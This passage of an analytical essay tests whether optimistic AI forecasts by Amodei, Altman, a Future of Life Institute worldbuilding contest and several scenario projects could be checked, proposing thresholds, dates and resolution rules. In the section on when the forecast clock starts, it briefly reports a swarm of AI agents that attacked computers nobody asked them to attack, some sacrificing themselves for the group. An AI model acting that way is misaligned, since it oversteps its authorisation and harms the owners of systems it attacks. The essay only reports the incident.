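Amodei supports the 95% cancer figure by pointing out that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which would eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At that rate, however, death rates would fall by 64% after 50 years and 87% after 100, and a 95% fall would take about 148 years. So his figure requires either more than the century of progress he expects AI to compress, or human research that would have sped up during that century even without AI.

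Amodei has no such trend for mental illness. He guesses that human scientists could cure or prevent most of it within 100 years, and that AI could therefore do it in 5 to 10. The work would combine new drugs, ways to measure and adjust the activity of individual neurons, better theories of how the brain computes, and behavioural help such as an AI coach. He has worked in neuroscience but notes that he is not an expert on psychiatric disease. Nobody knows how long the field would otherwise take to cure schizophrenia, so dividing that time by ten isn't very informative.

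Amodei is less confident about poverty, because economies depend on people and institutions more than laboratories do. He suggests perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, split equally between better economic decisions and the spread of new technology. He writes that this would raise sub-Saharan Africa's GDP per person from about $2,000 to China's current level in 5 to 10 years.

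At 20% a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's income per person is around $13,000, so the claim roughly holds for ten years but not for five. If the 20% refers to the whole economy instead of income per person, population growth of about 2.5% a year lowers the ten-year figure to $9,700. Amodei adds that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake the United States' current level of $75,000. To do that in ten years, a country would have to start at about $12,000, close to China's current level and well above that of most poor countries.

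Amodei makes almost no forecast about governance. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, and he worries that it will improve propaganda and surveillance. He instead proposes that democracies form a coalition, stay ahead in AI, keep advanced chips from their rivals, and share the benefits with countries that join them. He also hopes that AI could make courts more impartial and help people get the public services they are entitled to, though he admits that these ideas are somewhat vague.

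Amodei gives work the shortest treatment. In the short term, he expects people to stay employed because an AI that does 90% of a job makes the person who does the other 10% more productive. In the long run, he expects AI to become so good and so cheap that this stops being true, and society will need another way to distribute income. He doesn't estimate when the short term ends. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he saw a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts.

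Here is how the main claims do on the seven-part test:

| Part | Biology | Cancer | Lifespan | Mental illness | Growth in poor countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | "Years" of progress | Deaths and new cases | Length of life | None | GDP |
| Threshold | 50–100 | Down 95% | 150 years | "Most" illness cured | 20% a year |
| Date | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Same | Same | Same | Same |
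| Data source and resolution rule | None | None | None | None | None |
| Condition | Powerful AI, and everything goes right | Same | Same | Same | Same, plus great effort by governments and others |
| Probability | None ("my guess") | None ("seem possible") | None | None ("probably") | None ("dream scenario") |
| Comparison forecast | Human biologists without AI | Deaths falling 2% a year | One doubling per century | A cure in about 100 years | None |

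The bottom row is unusually good for a hopeful essay, because Amodei keeps asking what people would have achieved without AI. For biology as a whole, nobody can observe that comparison. Once AI is doing the research, we won't find out what human biologists would have discovered by 2126. The cancer claim is much easier to check because death rates are published every year and the trend is known. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the lifespan claim can't be settled in time, since nobody will have had the chance to reach 150.

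"Everything goes right" is a poor condition, because a defender could treat any disappointing result as proof that something had gone wrong. A better condition would list what has to go right, such as avoiding a major war and speeding up the approval process.

### When does the clock start?

The start condition is a bigger problem because it affects every column of the table. Amodei counts his 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI, and people haven't agreed on how to tell when that has happened.

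AI doesn't meet all six of Amodei's requirements at the same time. It roughly met the speed requirement when he wrote the essay, since he based it on how fast AI systems could already read and write. By late 2026 AI could prove unsolved theorems. Other parts have no obvious test, because critics disagree about which novels are extremely good, and "most relevant fields" doesn't specify which fields count or how many are enough.

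*Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, an undated commentary on an AGI journal's website, assessed a shortened version of the list. It rated the use of digital tools as well in progress, but called top human intelligence, long independent work and coordination between copies "significant obstacles". The rating for coordination now looks too pessimistic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents worked together in July 2026 to attack computers that nobody had asked them to attack, and how some sacrificed themselves for the group. Such agents may still be bad at coordinating laboratory work, though.

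The date from which a forecast's ten years are counted matters most when the forecast is failing. Suppose that cancer death rates have fallen by 30% by the end of 2036, which is more than the 18% expected from ten years of the old trend but far less than the forecast 95%. Someone who thinks powerful AI arrived in 2026 would have to call the forecast wrong, while someone who dates its arrival to 2030 could reply that there are four years left.

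A better rule would begin by dropping the single clock. A cancer forecast doesn't depend on whether AI can write novels. It depends on whether AI can do what Amodei calls the work of a virtual biologist, which includes choosing experiments, directing them and inventing new methods. A start condition for the biology claims might therefore look like this, with illustrative numbers:

> An AI system passes if it completes 20 biology projects set by an outside body and a panel of five biologists, named in advance, prefers its results to those of leading human teams on at least 15 of them. The forecast period starts on the day the system completes its last project. People may carry out the physical steps but may not choose them. The panel compares results without knowing who produced them, and does not consider drug approvals or death rates. Unreleased systems count if the panel can test them.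 If no system has passed by 31 December 2030, the forecast is void.

The panel has to ignore approvals and death rates because otherwise AI would count as powerful only once it had cured something, which is the outcome being forecast. The final sentence stops the forecast from staying open indefinitely, but it also gives the author an easy way to avoid being scored. The author should therefore publish a separate probability that the clock will have started by the end of 2030, and be scored on that as well.

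As of December 2026, the choice of start date moves the window by several years:

| How to date the start | Start | Window for the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's earliest date in 2024 | 2026 | 2031–2036 |
| His estimate by June 2026, "a year or two longer" | 2027–2028 | 2032–2038 |
| A strict panel that is satisfied only in 2030 | 2030 | 2035–2040 |

An advocate of the first row could point to that year's results in mathematics, while an advocate of the third could reply that biology requires laboratories and that being better than the best people at *every* task on a computer is an extremely high bar. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that AI is surpassing people "in domain after domain". That seems accurate, and because it happens one domain at a time, there may never be an obvious day on which to start counting.

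### Amodei's claims in 2026

In January 2026, Amodei repeated the definition of powerful AI almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), and again thought it could be only one or two years away. But he used the definition to introduce the risks instead of the benefits.

In September he restated the hopeful claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". This version drops the start condition, so read literally it puts the cures between September 2031 and September 2036, dates that anyone can check. The window is the same as in the first row of the table, so on its most aggressive timeline his forecast hasn't moved later in two years. But the wording is weaker, because "most major diseases" is vaguer than a 95% fall in cancer deaths, and "could" is compatible with no cures at all.

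In the same essay, Amodei calls for slowing AI down. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors, and that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. In November he announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A slowdown would push back the window in the 2024 version of the forecast but make the September version harder to fulfil, so readers will need to know which version he stands by.

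### Altman's calendar

Altman wrote that systems that can figure out novel insights would "likely" arrive in 2026, and that robots that can do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027. He predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He imagined that by 2035 people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next.

Altman put no thresholds on any of this. The essay's most exact figures, 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and 0.000085 gallons of water for an average ChatGPT query, describe the present. He could have defined abundant energy with a number too, such as a price per kilowatt-hour. He writes that the 2030s may not be wildly different in the most important ways, because people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He then writes that the decade will probably be wildly different from any earlier time. Both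 claims can be true, but it's hard to imagine a version of the 2030s that would contradict them.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz called the 2026 and 2027 claims bold, depending on what "may", "novel insights" and "tasks in the real world" meant. The 2026 claim can now be checked.

**The forecast of novel insights in 2026** came true. In late November and early December, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in encryption systems now in use, according to *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's account of an interview with Altman. Generations of cryptographers had missed these weaknesses. The National Security Agency urged a faster switch to new encryption, and eight technology companies moved their own deadlines forward to the first half of 2027. *Why Sam Altman is against a single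 superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), a summary of an October interview, also mentions OpenAI's internal experiments proving problems like Navier–Stokes, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Altman's claim would have met a demanding threshold, such as a result that specialists had failed to find for at least ten years and that others could verify. It would also have met a trivial one. Two months before the essay, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that scientists were already using the company's models to generate useful new ideas. Altman deserves credit for being right, but it's impossible to say how much. If "likely" meant 60%, his Brier score on this claim is 0.16, and if it meant 95%, it is 0.0025.

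A novel insight also doesn't benefit people by itself. The first practical effect of the discoveries in cryptography is that companies and governments have to replace a lot of working software quickly. Altman's correct forecast about capability is evidence for one step of his hopeful argument, but it doesn't show how much better people's lives will become.

**Robots in 2027.** Altman's forecast that 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world has a year left, and it is hard to grade for two reasons. Factory robots and robot vacuum cleaners were doing such tasks long before 2025, so on a loose reading the claim was true when he made it. And because he said "may", it can't be false on any reading. He clearly meant more general robots, which don't seem to have arrived. 凤凰网 reports that the December interview turned to whether robots were about to have their "ChatGPT moment", which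 suggests they hadn't had it yet.

A checkable version of Altman's forecast would name a product and a test. For example, he could forecast that by 31 December 2027, at least one company will sell a general-purpose robot that completes 16 of 20 listed household jobs in homes it has never seen, with nobody controlling it remotely. He would also need to replace "may" with a percentage.

### A thousand years in one

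Altman has since become more expansive about the benefits and more worried about the risks. In July 2026 he told Fortune that he was looking beyond superintelligence for the first time in over a decade. In October he told Cheeky Pint that his field had not done a great job of explaining why the potential downsides were worth it. He said people hear that a model will cure cancer "someday" and that they will have no job and no control over their future.

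On a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Sanders points out that the singularity has no agreed threshold or date, and Altman said that he couldn't make a confident prediction even about 2029. He expects AI to end the common cold. He also wants governments to limit how far AI gets ahead of people, at least until people can catch up, though he finds this hard to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist".

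Altman disagrees with Amodei about speed. In the same interview, he said that a year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026). Amodei argues for about ten years of progress per year in biology and was very sceptical of a hundred. Part of the gap may come from the subject. In mathematics, a model can try thousands of ideas without waiting for a cell to divide, so the obstacle is computing power, which Altman names as the bottleneck. But Altman agrees that a drug found within weeks would still have to go through trials, manufacturing and approval. The two men might agree about treatments and still differ by a factor of 10 to 100 on discoveries, so a forecast of "years of progress" needs to specify which it counts.

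Altman also said that GDP may fall while quality of life rises a lot, because AI will make things cheap. This is possible for GDP in current dollars. *Real* GDP corrects for falling prices, so cheaper goods alone would not reduce it, although it does miss much of what people get for free. If he doesn't trust GDP, he should name another measure before the results come in. Otherwise optimists can claim success whether GDP rises or falls.

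### Do the essays serve their companies?

Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) described many of Altman's statements as "hustles" or "pitches". Quartz was milder about Amodei's January essay, reading it partly as "a positioning statement" for a company at the frontier. Amodei anticipated such criticism in 2024, when he said that one reason he usually says little about AI's benefits is the risk of sounding like a propagandist.

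Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, thinks Amodei writes because he feels obliged to describe what he sees coming, not to protect his market position, and she credits him with conceding where he could be wrong. *Machines of Loving Grace* does contain concessions that a sales pitch would leave out, such as that there is no reason to think AI will favour democracy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei opens the later essays by asserting AI's great potential instead of arguing for it.

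Readers can't settle this by guessing at motives, and a self-interested forecast can still be correct. A better reply to the critics is that making a specific claim exposes its author to being proved wrong. By that standard Amodei risks more than Altman, because people could hold the forecast of a 95% fall in cancer deaths against him, while Altman wrote only about what robots "may" do, which no outcome could prove wrong. But a promise can attract investors and staff now, and nobody could show that Amodei's health claims had failed until 2036, or later if he disputes when the forecast period began.

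He could shorten that wait by making a forecast from his own argument. He thinks biology now produces about one discovery a year as important as CRISPR, and that powerful AI would raise this to ten or more. A panel of biologists could begin counting such discoveries in the first year after the start date. The panel would sometimes misjudge a recent discovery, but it should be able to distinguish one a year from ten long before the effect on cancer is known.

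## Positive futures written in contests and workshops

Amodei and Altman chose which questions about the future to answer. Several organisations have instead asked groups of people to work out a good future with AI, sometimes under written rules about what to include.

The World Economic Forum ran workshops to imagine good economies in which machines could do most of the work people do now. Its report *Positive AI Economic Futures*, published in November 2021, described six futures: shared economic prosperity, realigned companies, flexible labour markets, human-centric AI, fulfilling jobs, and civic empowerment and human flourishing. None of these labels includes a measure or a date. "Fulfilling jobs" could mean that most people have work they like, or that the few remaining jobs are pleasant. It is also unclear whether one country could have all six at once.

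### A contest with rules

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for its warnings about AI, made consistency a condition of entry. In January 2022 it offered prizes for descriptions of the year 2045 that were both plausible and desirable. Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* sets out the ground rules:

- AGI has existed for at least five years.
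- Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
- The United States, the EU and China maintain an uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
- The world has avoided major wars and other global disasters.
- Life in 2045 is not dystopian, and the outlook is bright.

Each team had to submit a timeline from 2022 to 2045, two short stories about a day in someone's life, answers to 14 questions, and a piece of art, music or video. A complete timeline had at least two events and one data point for every year, or 48 events and 24 data points in total. Teams that skipped years were at a disadvantage, and the organisers disqualified any that covered fewer than ten.

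According to Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams from 44 countries entered, and 20 became finalists.

The organisers required a number for every year, but a number is hard to check if it is loosely defined. Their own example of a data point, "GDP rises by 25%", doesn't specify the country or whether the figure adjusts for inflation. Some of the questions were more specific. One asked whether wealth would be more or less equal than in 2022, as measured by Gini coefficients, and by how much. Another asked for the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%. An answer to either would have a measure, a threshold and a date, but no probability.

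The organisers told entrants that worldbuilding "is not prediction". They wanted to encourage hopeful thinking, find policy ideas, meet new collaborators and improve their own messaging, and an entry could help with all of these even if every number in it turned out to be wrong.

### Core Central and Hall of Mirrors

One of the two second prizes went to *Core Central*, by a team from two Cambridge research centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. In outline, its history runs like this:

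1. Funding for alignment research rises from the late 2020s, as described in CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022).
2. AGI arrives by 2040 at the latest, because the ground rules require it.
3. One central AGI system becomes the model for governing the whole world.
4. The world eventually moves beyond nation states.

The last step fits poorly with the rule that the United States, the EU and China still balance each other in 2045. In its podcast about the contest, *Imagine a World*, the Future of Life Institute praised the entry's realistic messiness and attributed it to the seven team members working out their world as they went along.

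A prize-winning story could describe a future that its own writer thought unlikely. *Hall of Mirrors* won a third prize, but one of its writers told the Future of Life Institute that AGI would probably develop much more slowly than in the story, and that this slower pace was why humanity would probably survive. The writer found it "extremely contrived" that AGI would arrive as fast as it does in the story and that people would still handle it well enough to have "more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival".

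Some entries may be more useful as sources of plans. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mako Yass's *To Light* proposes tests that would reveal an AI system's true intentions before its release. Policymakers could take up that idea even if they doubted the rest of Yass's vision of 2045. The institute hoped for results like this, and said several of its policy projects had started at a 2019 worldbuilding event.

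### Were the ground rules themselves plausible?

Readers of the launch post doubted that any entry could follow the rules and still be plausible. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and a world changed beyond recognition soon after. If so, a world five years after AGI could not still have a familiar balance of power between three blocs.

An organiser replied that the aim was a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting", and that a slower transition was possible. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus then gave about a 20% chance that more than five years would pass between AGI and superintelligence.

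That figure supports the critics as much as the organiser. If superintelligence would break the ground rules, then by the conjunction rule no entry could have had more than about a 20% chance of coming true, even before accounting for wars or the rise of India. The organiser's answer was that superintelligence need not transform everything at once.

Another commenter made the rules workable by choosing a convenient definition of AGI. Suppose the world economy doubles over eight years, growing about 9% a year, and then doubles again in two. If AGI means the AI that exists halfway through the first doubling, it exists for the last four years of that doubling and the two years of the next, or six years in all, before growth becomes explosive. This works, but two people could then agree on every event between now and 2045 and still disagree about whether the first ground rule had held. Amodei's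 start condition has the same weakness.

### Tool AI and d/acc

In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, published *AI Pathways*, a pair of future scenarios, neither of which depends on AGI. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios, which run to 2035, after interviews and rounds of feedback with 26 experts, 13 for each scenario.

In the **Tool AI** scenario, people build powerful systems with little ability to act on their own, and use them to get many of the benefits that others expect from AGI. Funds that own shares in AI infrastructure and robots pay dividends to citizens. In the **d/acc** scenario, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, progress comes from many small groups, and protective technologies advance fastest. For example, communities run their own solar panels and batteries, and scientists divide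 their careers between universities, companies and open-source projects.

The project team reported that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred something like Tool AI, at least for the near term. A reader of the Foresight Institute's launch post was surprised, because only one of 39 respondents to the reader's own survey on the same forum had voted for banning AI agents. The team replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that would leave AGI available later, and might have answered differently about a permanent limit. The experts' preference is not a forecast, and the Tool AI future would require the leading companies to reverse course, since their models already worked as agents by late 2026.

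The d/acc scenario was detailed enough for the same reader to raise specific objections, which would have been much harder if it had only promised "resilient communities." It describes microgrids, local electricity networks that make money by trading power and can disconnect from the main grid during a blackout. The reader replied that batteries are far too expensive to store several days of electricity, and that farms in shipping containers would waste energy if they relied on artificial light.

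The institute also worked with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions based on milestones in the two scenarios. Metaculus was a good choice because its questions need a date and a resolution rule, and its users supply the probabilities. But the contest, which ended in November 2025, awarded its $5,000 in prizes to the eight people who wrote the best comments rather than to the most accurate forecasters. According to the project page, the questions remain open for forecasts until 2030. The page doesn't give any of the forecasters' answers, so its readers get two detailed scenarios without learning how likely anyone thinks the milestones are.

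An earlier project, also called AI Pathways, did attach probabilities to its scenarios for 2030. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute brought together professional forecasters and subject experts for it in 2023. The project used this more rigorous method to find policies that would reduce the risk from misaligned AI, not to describe a positive future.

### Five scenarios that nobody wrote to be hopeful

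In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios, each with two endings, for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The think tank wanted to help policymakers prepare for a range of outcomes, good or bad.

They began with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and narrowed them to nine, each of which either happens or doesn't, giving 2^9 = 512 combinations. They discarded the ones they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types. For example, they ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China in a world where AI can't speed up AI research, because neither government would then see AI as urgent enough to race over.

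The Centre for Future Generations left out one hopeful kind of scenario, in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. It says it did this "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy. That is sensible for a planning exercise, but it means the share of scenarios that end well is not evidence of how likely a good outcome is.

The most optimistic ending in the "Plateau" scenario is "A bright winter". AI developers run short of good training data, a huge training run in 2027 gives disappointing results, and AI stocks crash. People then have time to adapt, large organisations defend themselves against cybercrime, and by 2029 AI is a widely available tool. This future would have been ineligible for the Future of Life Institute's contest because it never reaches AGI.

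Parts of the scenario can already be checked. In the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, progress in AI capabilities has "further plateaued" by late 2026. AI has instead been advancing faster than before, and its recent results in mathematics and cryptography are hard to reconcile with a plateau. This doesn't count against the centre, because it also wrote scenarios with rapid progress and never said how likely each one was. Without probabilities, a set of scenarios that covers most of the possibilities can hardly be wrong. If the centre had given the plateau a 20% chance, its Brier score on that claim would be 0.04, and at 60% it would be 0.36.

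### One dated claim from each project

The World Economic Forum's six headings have no dates to test. Here is one claim from each of the other three projects:

| Part | Contest (*Core Central*): more alignment funding | AI Pathways (d/acc): profitable microgrids | Centre for Future Generations: a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Money for alignment research, from unspecified funders | Microgrids' profits, place unspecified | "Capabilities progress" |
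| Threshold | Any rise | Any profit | None |
| Date | From the late 2020s | By 2035 | Late 2026 |
| Data source and resolution rule | None | None | None |
| Condition | The contest's ground rules | Society takes the d/acc path | AI hits "a hard ceiling" |
| Probability | None | None | None |
| Comparison forecast | None | None | None |

The funding claim is so modest that it would probably come true in most futures, including terrible ones. A frightening accident could increase spending on alignment faster than good planning would. The microgrid claim needs to specify a number of households, since one profitable microgrid would satisfy it. The plateau claim is circular, because the scenario assumes that capabilities hit a ceiling and then describes them levelling off.

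The Centre for Future Generations made claims that are much easier to check in its description of its method than in its stories. The team had to define each factor to decide whether it was present. Large-scale misuse means more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or a shift of more than 3% in an election result. Job loss means that US unemployment is at least five percentage points higher than it would have been without AI. An international safety agreement has to be binding and cover at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China.

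The definitions aren't perfect. The table of factors defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year, while the passage that uses this factor to eliminate scenarios describes it as at least a year. Still, the definition of an agreement needs only a few additions to become a forecast. The date, source and probability here are illustrative:

> There is a 10% chance that, by 31 December 2030, at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, will have signed a binding agreement that restricts the development of AI models above a stated level of computing power. The official text and list of signatories will settle the question.

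*AI 2040* depends on a deal between two of these three powers, so supporters and critics of that plan could both learn from the answer.

### Timelines, consistency and prizes

The contest entries were easier to check than the World Economic Forum's headings because teams had to write timelines with dates and some numbers. By the end of 2026, five years of every complete timeline will be over. If all 20 finalists filled in every year, someone could then compare at least 100 data points with what happened, much as Lifland and Kokotajlo did for AI 2027.

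Consistency rules can expose contradictions, such as a team abolishing nation states in one answer and relying on them in another, but a consistent timeline can still have every number wrong. The short stories mainly make a world more vivid. That is valuable in a vision because people disagree about what makes a good life, and they can react to a description of an ordinary day in 2045 more easily than to a Gini coefficient. The vivid detail also fills a gap that *AI 2040* leaves, but it gives no reason to think that the future described will happen.

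Adding probabilities to the timelines would be hard because the ground rules describe the whole period up to 2045. If teams estimated how likely each data point is on the condition that the rules hold, even a forecast for 2027 could not be scored until 18 years later. A major war in 2031 would show that the condition had failed, but nobody could confirm before 2045 that it had held. Teams would do better to give unconditional probabilities for the first five years and condition only the later ones on the ground rules.

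The prizes would have to change as well. The Future of Life Institute closed its contest in April 2022 and planned to announce the winners that June, when almost none of the timeline could be checked. Existential Hope, the Foresight Institute programme behind AI Pathways, held a new worldbuilding challenge in 2026, with $5,000 for the best overall world and $1,000 each for the best visuals, technology, institution and transformed sector, and the most inspiring vision. A future contest could hold back part of its prize money for five years and pay it to the team whose numerical forecasts for those years were most accurate.

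## Why accounts of success stay vague, and whether they should be specific

The Future of Life Institute got its contest entrants to put numbers on a good future by asking for a data point for every year. Hopeful writers can therefore be specific when pressed, but most aren't otherwise, and people have offered quite different explanations for this. Each explanation implies which texts should be vague, so the scenarios, essays and contests described so far can roughly test them.

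### One broken part is enough for failure

A good future with advanced AI might require many things to go right, just as a rocket needs thousands of parts to work and can be destroyed by one bad seal. Someone writing about an AI disaster can pick a single cause, such as a system with the wrong goals or an engineered virus, while someone writing about success has to explain how alignment, jobs, democracy and relations between the great powers all turned out well. Accounts of success may stay vague because explaining all of this takes much more work than writing "abundance".

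The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-run future, considers a related idea, that the value of a future is the product of several factors. Suppose there are six factors and a future achieves 80% of what is possible on each. Multiplying them gives

0.8^6 ≈ 0.26

or about a quarter of the possible value. If value is the average of the six, the same future achieves 80%. So whether one flaw ruins everything depends on how good things combine. Multiplying seems right for survival, since dead people can't enjoy anything else, but it is less obviously right for, say, health and art.

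The argument that success requires many things to go right supports the claim that *something* will go wrong, because that can happen in many ways, but it doesn't support a particular disaster told step by step. The race ending of AI 2027 also requires a chain of events, and the same team put dates and figures into both that story and AI 2040. A hopeful scenario may take longer to write because it has more parts to describe, but that didn't stop the team from being specific.

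The argument also depends on the assumption that success means everything going well at once. A large fall in cancer deaths needs good drugs, quick trials and hospitals that can deliver the treatment, but not a solution to unemployment.

A weaker version, that harm is easier to define because people already count it, seems more plausible. The Centre for Future Generations set thresholds for large-scale misuse in deaths and dollars, while its most optimistic ending, "Plateau", describes AI only as a widely available tool. But the centre also defined an international safety agreement by who signs it, so good outcomes can have thresholds too.

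### Detail loses supporters

Almost everyone would like a better world, but people disagree about what a good life is, so each detail added to a vision of the future gives someone a reason to reject it. Holden Karnofsky describes three problems in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*. Utopias sound *dull* because people get much of their meaning, humour and friendship from struggling with things. They sound *homogeneous* because any one picture of daily life appeals to only a small part of the population. They sound *alien* because a world very different from ours is missing things that we value but can't easily name.

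Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and study. He admits that each sentence of the description sounds like an improvement for most people, but he still pictures fake smiles and half-hearted tennis. His impression worsens when he learns that the members raise children communally and have a taboo on personal thanks. He concludes that a utopia built around the abstract idea of choice is hard to picture, while a concrete one puts people off.

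Karnofsky also asked several hundred people to rate descriptions of utopia in an online survey, and no description averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. The highest-rated was a world where you can do whatever you want as long as you don't interfere with anyone else's life. The one built around government scored very poorly, although most respondents were on the political left. The top description also promised that everyone would be rich, fulfilled and surrounded by friends, which is hard to object to. A version without those promises still came third, so freedom seems to have some appeal of its own. Karnofsky didn't test short and long versions of the same utopia, so his results don't show whether detail made the descriptions less popular.

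George Orwell made a similar complaint in *Can Socialists Be Happy?*, written for the weekly Tribune under the name John Freeman (1943). He thought that people can imagine happiness only as relief from something. Dickens's Cratchit family seem happy at Christmas because for once they have enough to eat. Orwell thought Swift was brilliant at attacking human society, but found the horses he invented as an admirable race remarkably dreary. Writers had described Hell in convincing detail but pictured Heaven as gold, jewels and endless hymns. People now notice much the same contrast between fearful and hopeful accounts of AI.

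Orwell mocked the inventors of utopias by comparing them to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. But toothache would be a good subject for a checkable forecast, because it is easy to define and everyone who has it wants it to stop. Orwell noted that nobody could deny wanting to abolish the things H. G. Wells wanted to abolish, such as war, poverty and disease. People objected only to living in the hygienic garden suburb that Wells put in their place.

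This explains much about AI 2040, which says little about daily life and still struck its critics as bleak. It also fits the World Economic Forum's "fulfilling jobs", a phrase almost anyone can accept because it doesn't specify the jobs. It explains much less about why optimistic visions lack dates and thresholds. A forecast that cancer deaths will halve by 2045, for example, seems unlikely to lose any supporters.

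A recent poll suggests that people object to more than the details of optimistic visions. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies describe as success. Of those polled, 65% opposed a world without work and 20% welcomed it, while 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. Teslo thinks these visions are appealing at a glance but lose their appeal once people consider what life under them would be like. That may be true, but "a world without work" gives very little detail, so many respondents may simply dislike the idea.

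Beatrice Erkers, who co-wrote AI Pathways, asked two novelists what human flourishing would look like, and they talked about work far more than she had expected (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row*).

Karnofsky doesn't think the problem is hopeless. His follow-up essay offers a way of picturing utopia that starts with "the status quo plus a contained, specific set of changes" and works up to radical futures, as icely summarizes it in *icely's shortform*. A checkable forecast also starts with the present world and changes one number.

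### Amodei's reasons for saying little

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gave four reasons for having said so little about the benefits of AI:

- Market forces will bring many of the benefits anyway, whereas people can still change the risks, so he can do more good by talking about risks.
- A company that praises its own technology sounds like a propagandist.
- It is dangerous for the heads of companies to talk like prophets leading their people to salvation.
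- Talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes the subject seem unreal and puts most people off.

These are reasons to say nothing rather than to be vague. If Amodei was worried about sounding like a propagandist, a forecast that could be proved wrong would have helped more than a vague one. A death rate with a date attached would also sound less like science fiction. Only the worry about sounding like a prophet counts against detail, and mainly against detail about how other people should live.

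The argument that markets will deliver AI's benefits by default has held up poorly. By 2026 Amodei expected AI to overload the drug approval process unless governments reformed it, so one of the largest benefits won't come from markets alone. Dated forecasts are a good way to find such obstacles, because anyone who forecasts when patients will get a drug has to consider how long approval takes.

### Hopes that shrank as AI came closer

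Another explanation is historical. Some of the first people to worry about AI safety met on a mailing list where they discussed an intelligence explosion and colonising the universe. As AI improved, the people who most feared extinction concentrated on preventing it, those who worked on policy avoided anything that might make them look weird, and researchers turned to practical problems with existing models. OpenAI and DeepMind both began as attempts at AGI that seemed unlikely to succeed, and later had products to sell. That left the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, as the loudest optimists, and many of them said surprisingly little about the future beyond successful start-ups.

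This describes the early 2020s better than 2026. Amodei, Altman, the Foresight Institute and the AI Futures Project have all published hopeful accounts since 2024, and icely lists many more, including over 70 posts by Max Harms.

A hope can also be large without being specific. Colonising the universe, for example, is an enormous hope with no date. If anything, smaller hopes should have made optimists more specific.

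Even a long plan can reach readers without much detail. *Solve Everything*, a 92-page plan for "abundance by 2035", appeared online in February 2026. Daily Friend's *The giddy side of AI* (2026) calls it carefully considered and deeply researched, but reduces it to the claim that AI will cure all of humanity's ills and satisfy all our material needs.

### Promises that nobody can check

A promise attracts investors and staff immediately, but a company suffers for breaking it only if someone can show that it did. Companies therefore risk little by making promises that nobody can check.

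If this is the main explanation, we would expect companies to be vague about distant benefits and precise about things outsiders will soon see anyway. Hassabis's vague talk of ending disease fits well, since Isomorphic Labs named a year for its clinical trials. Altman's prediction that robots "may" arrive in 2027 fits too. Amodei's prediction of a 95% fall in cancer deaths fits less well, although he left room to argue about the start date.

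But the World Economic Forum had no AI model to sell, and its six futures are vaguer than either essay. So vagueness doesn't require a commercial motive, though such a motive may make it worse.

Companies might also gain from frightening claims. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, writes that the AI industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. A technology that could end the world sounds like a powerful thing to own, and nobody can check the claim in advance. If Ball is right, commercial advantage would explain why companies are vague about the distant future in general, but not why hopeful accounts are vaguer than fearful ones.

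### What studies of the texts have measured

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Héctor Pérez-Urbina, 2025) is the most systematic study of what AI executives write. It covers 14 texts published between 2017 and 2025 by members of what Pérez-Urbina calls the AI executive elite. The doctrine in the title is an excessive trust that technology is the best way to solve complicated social problems.

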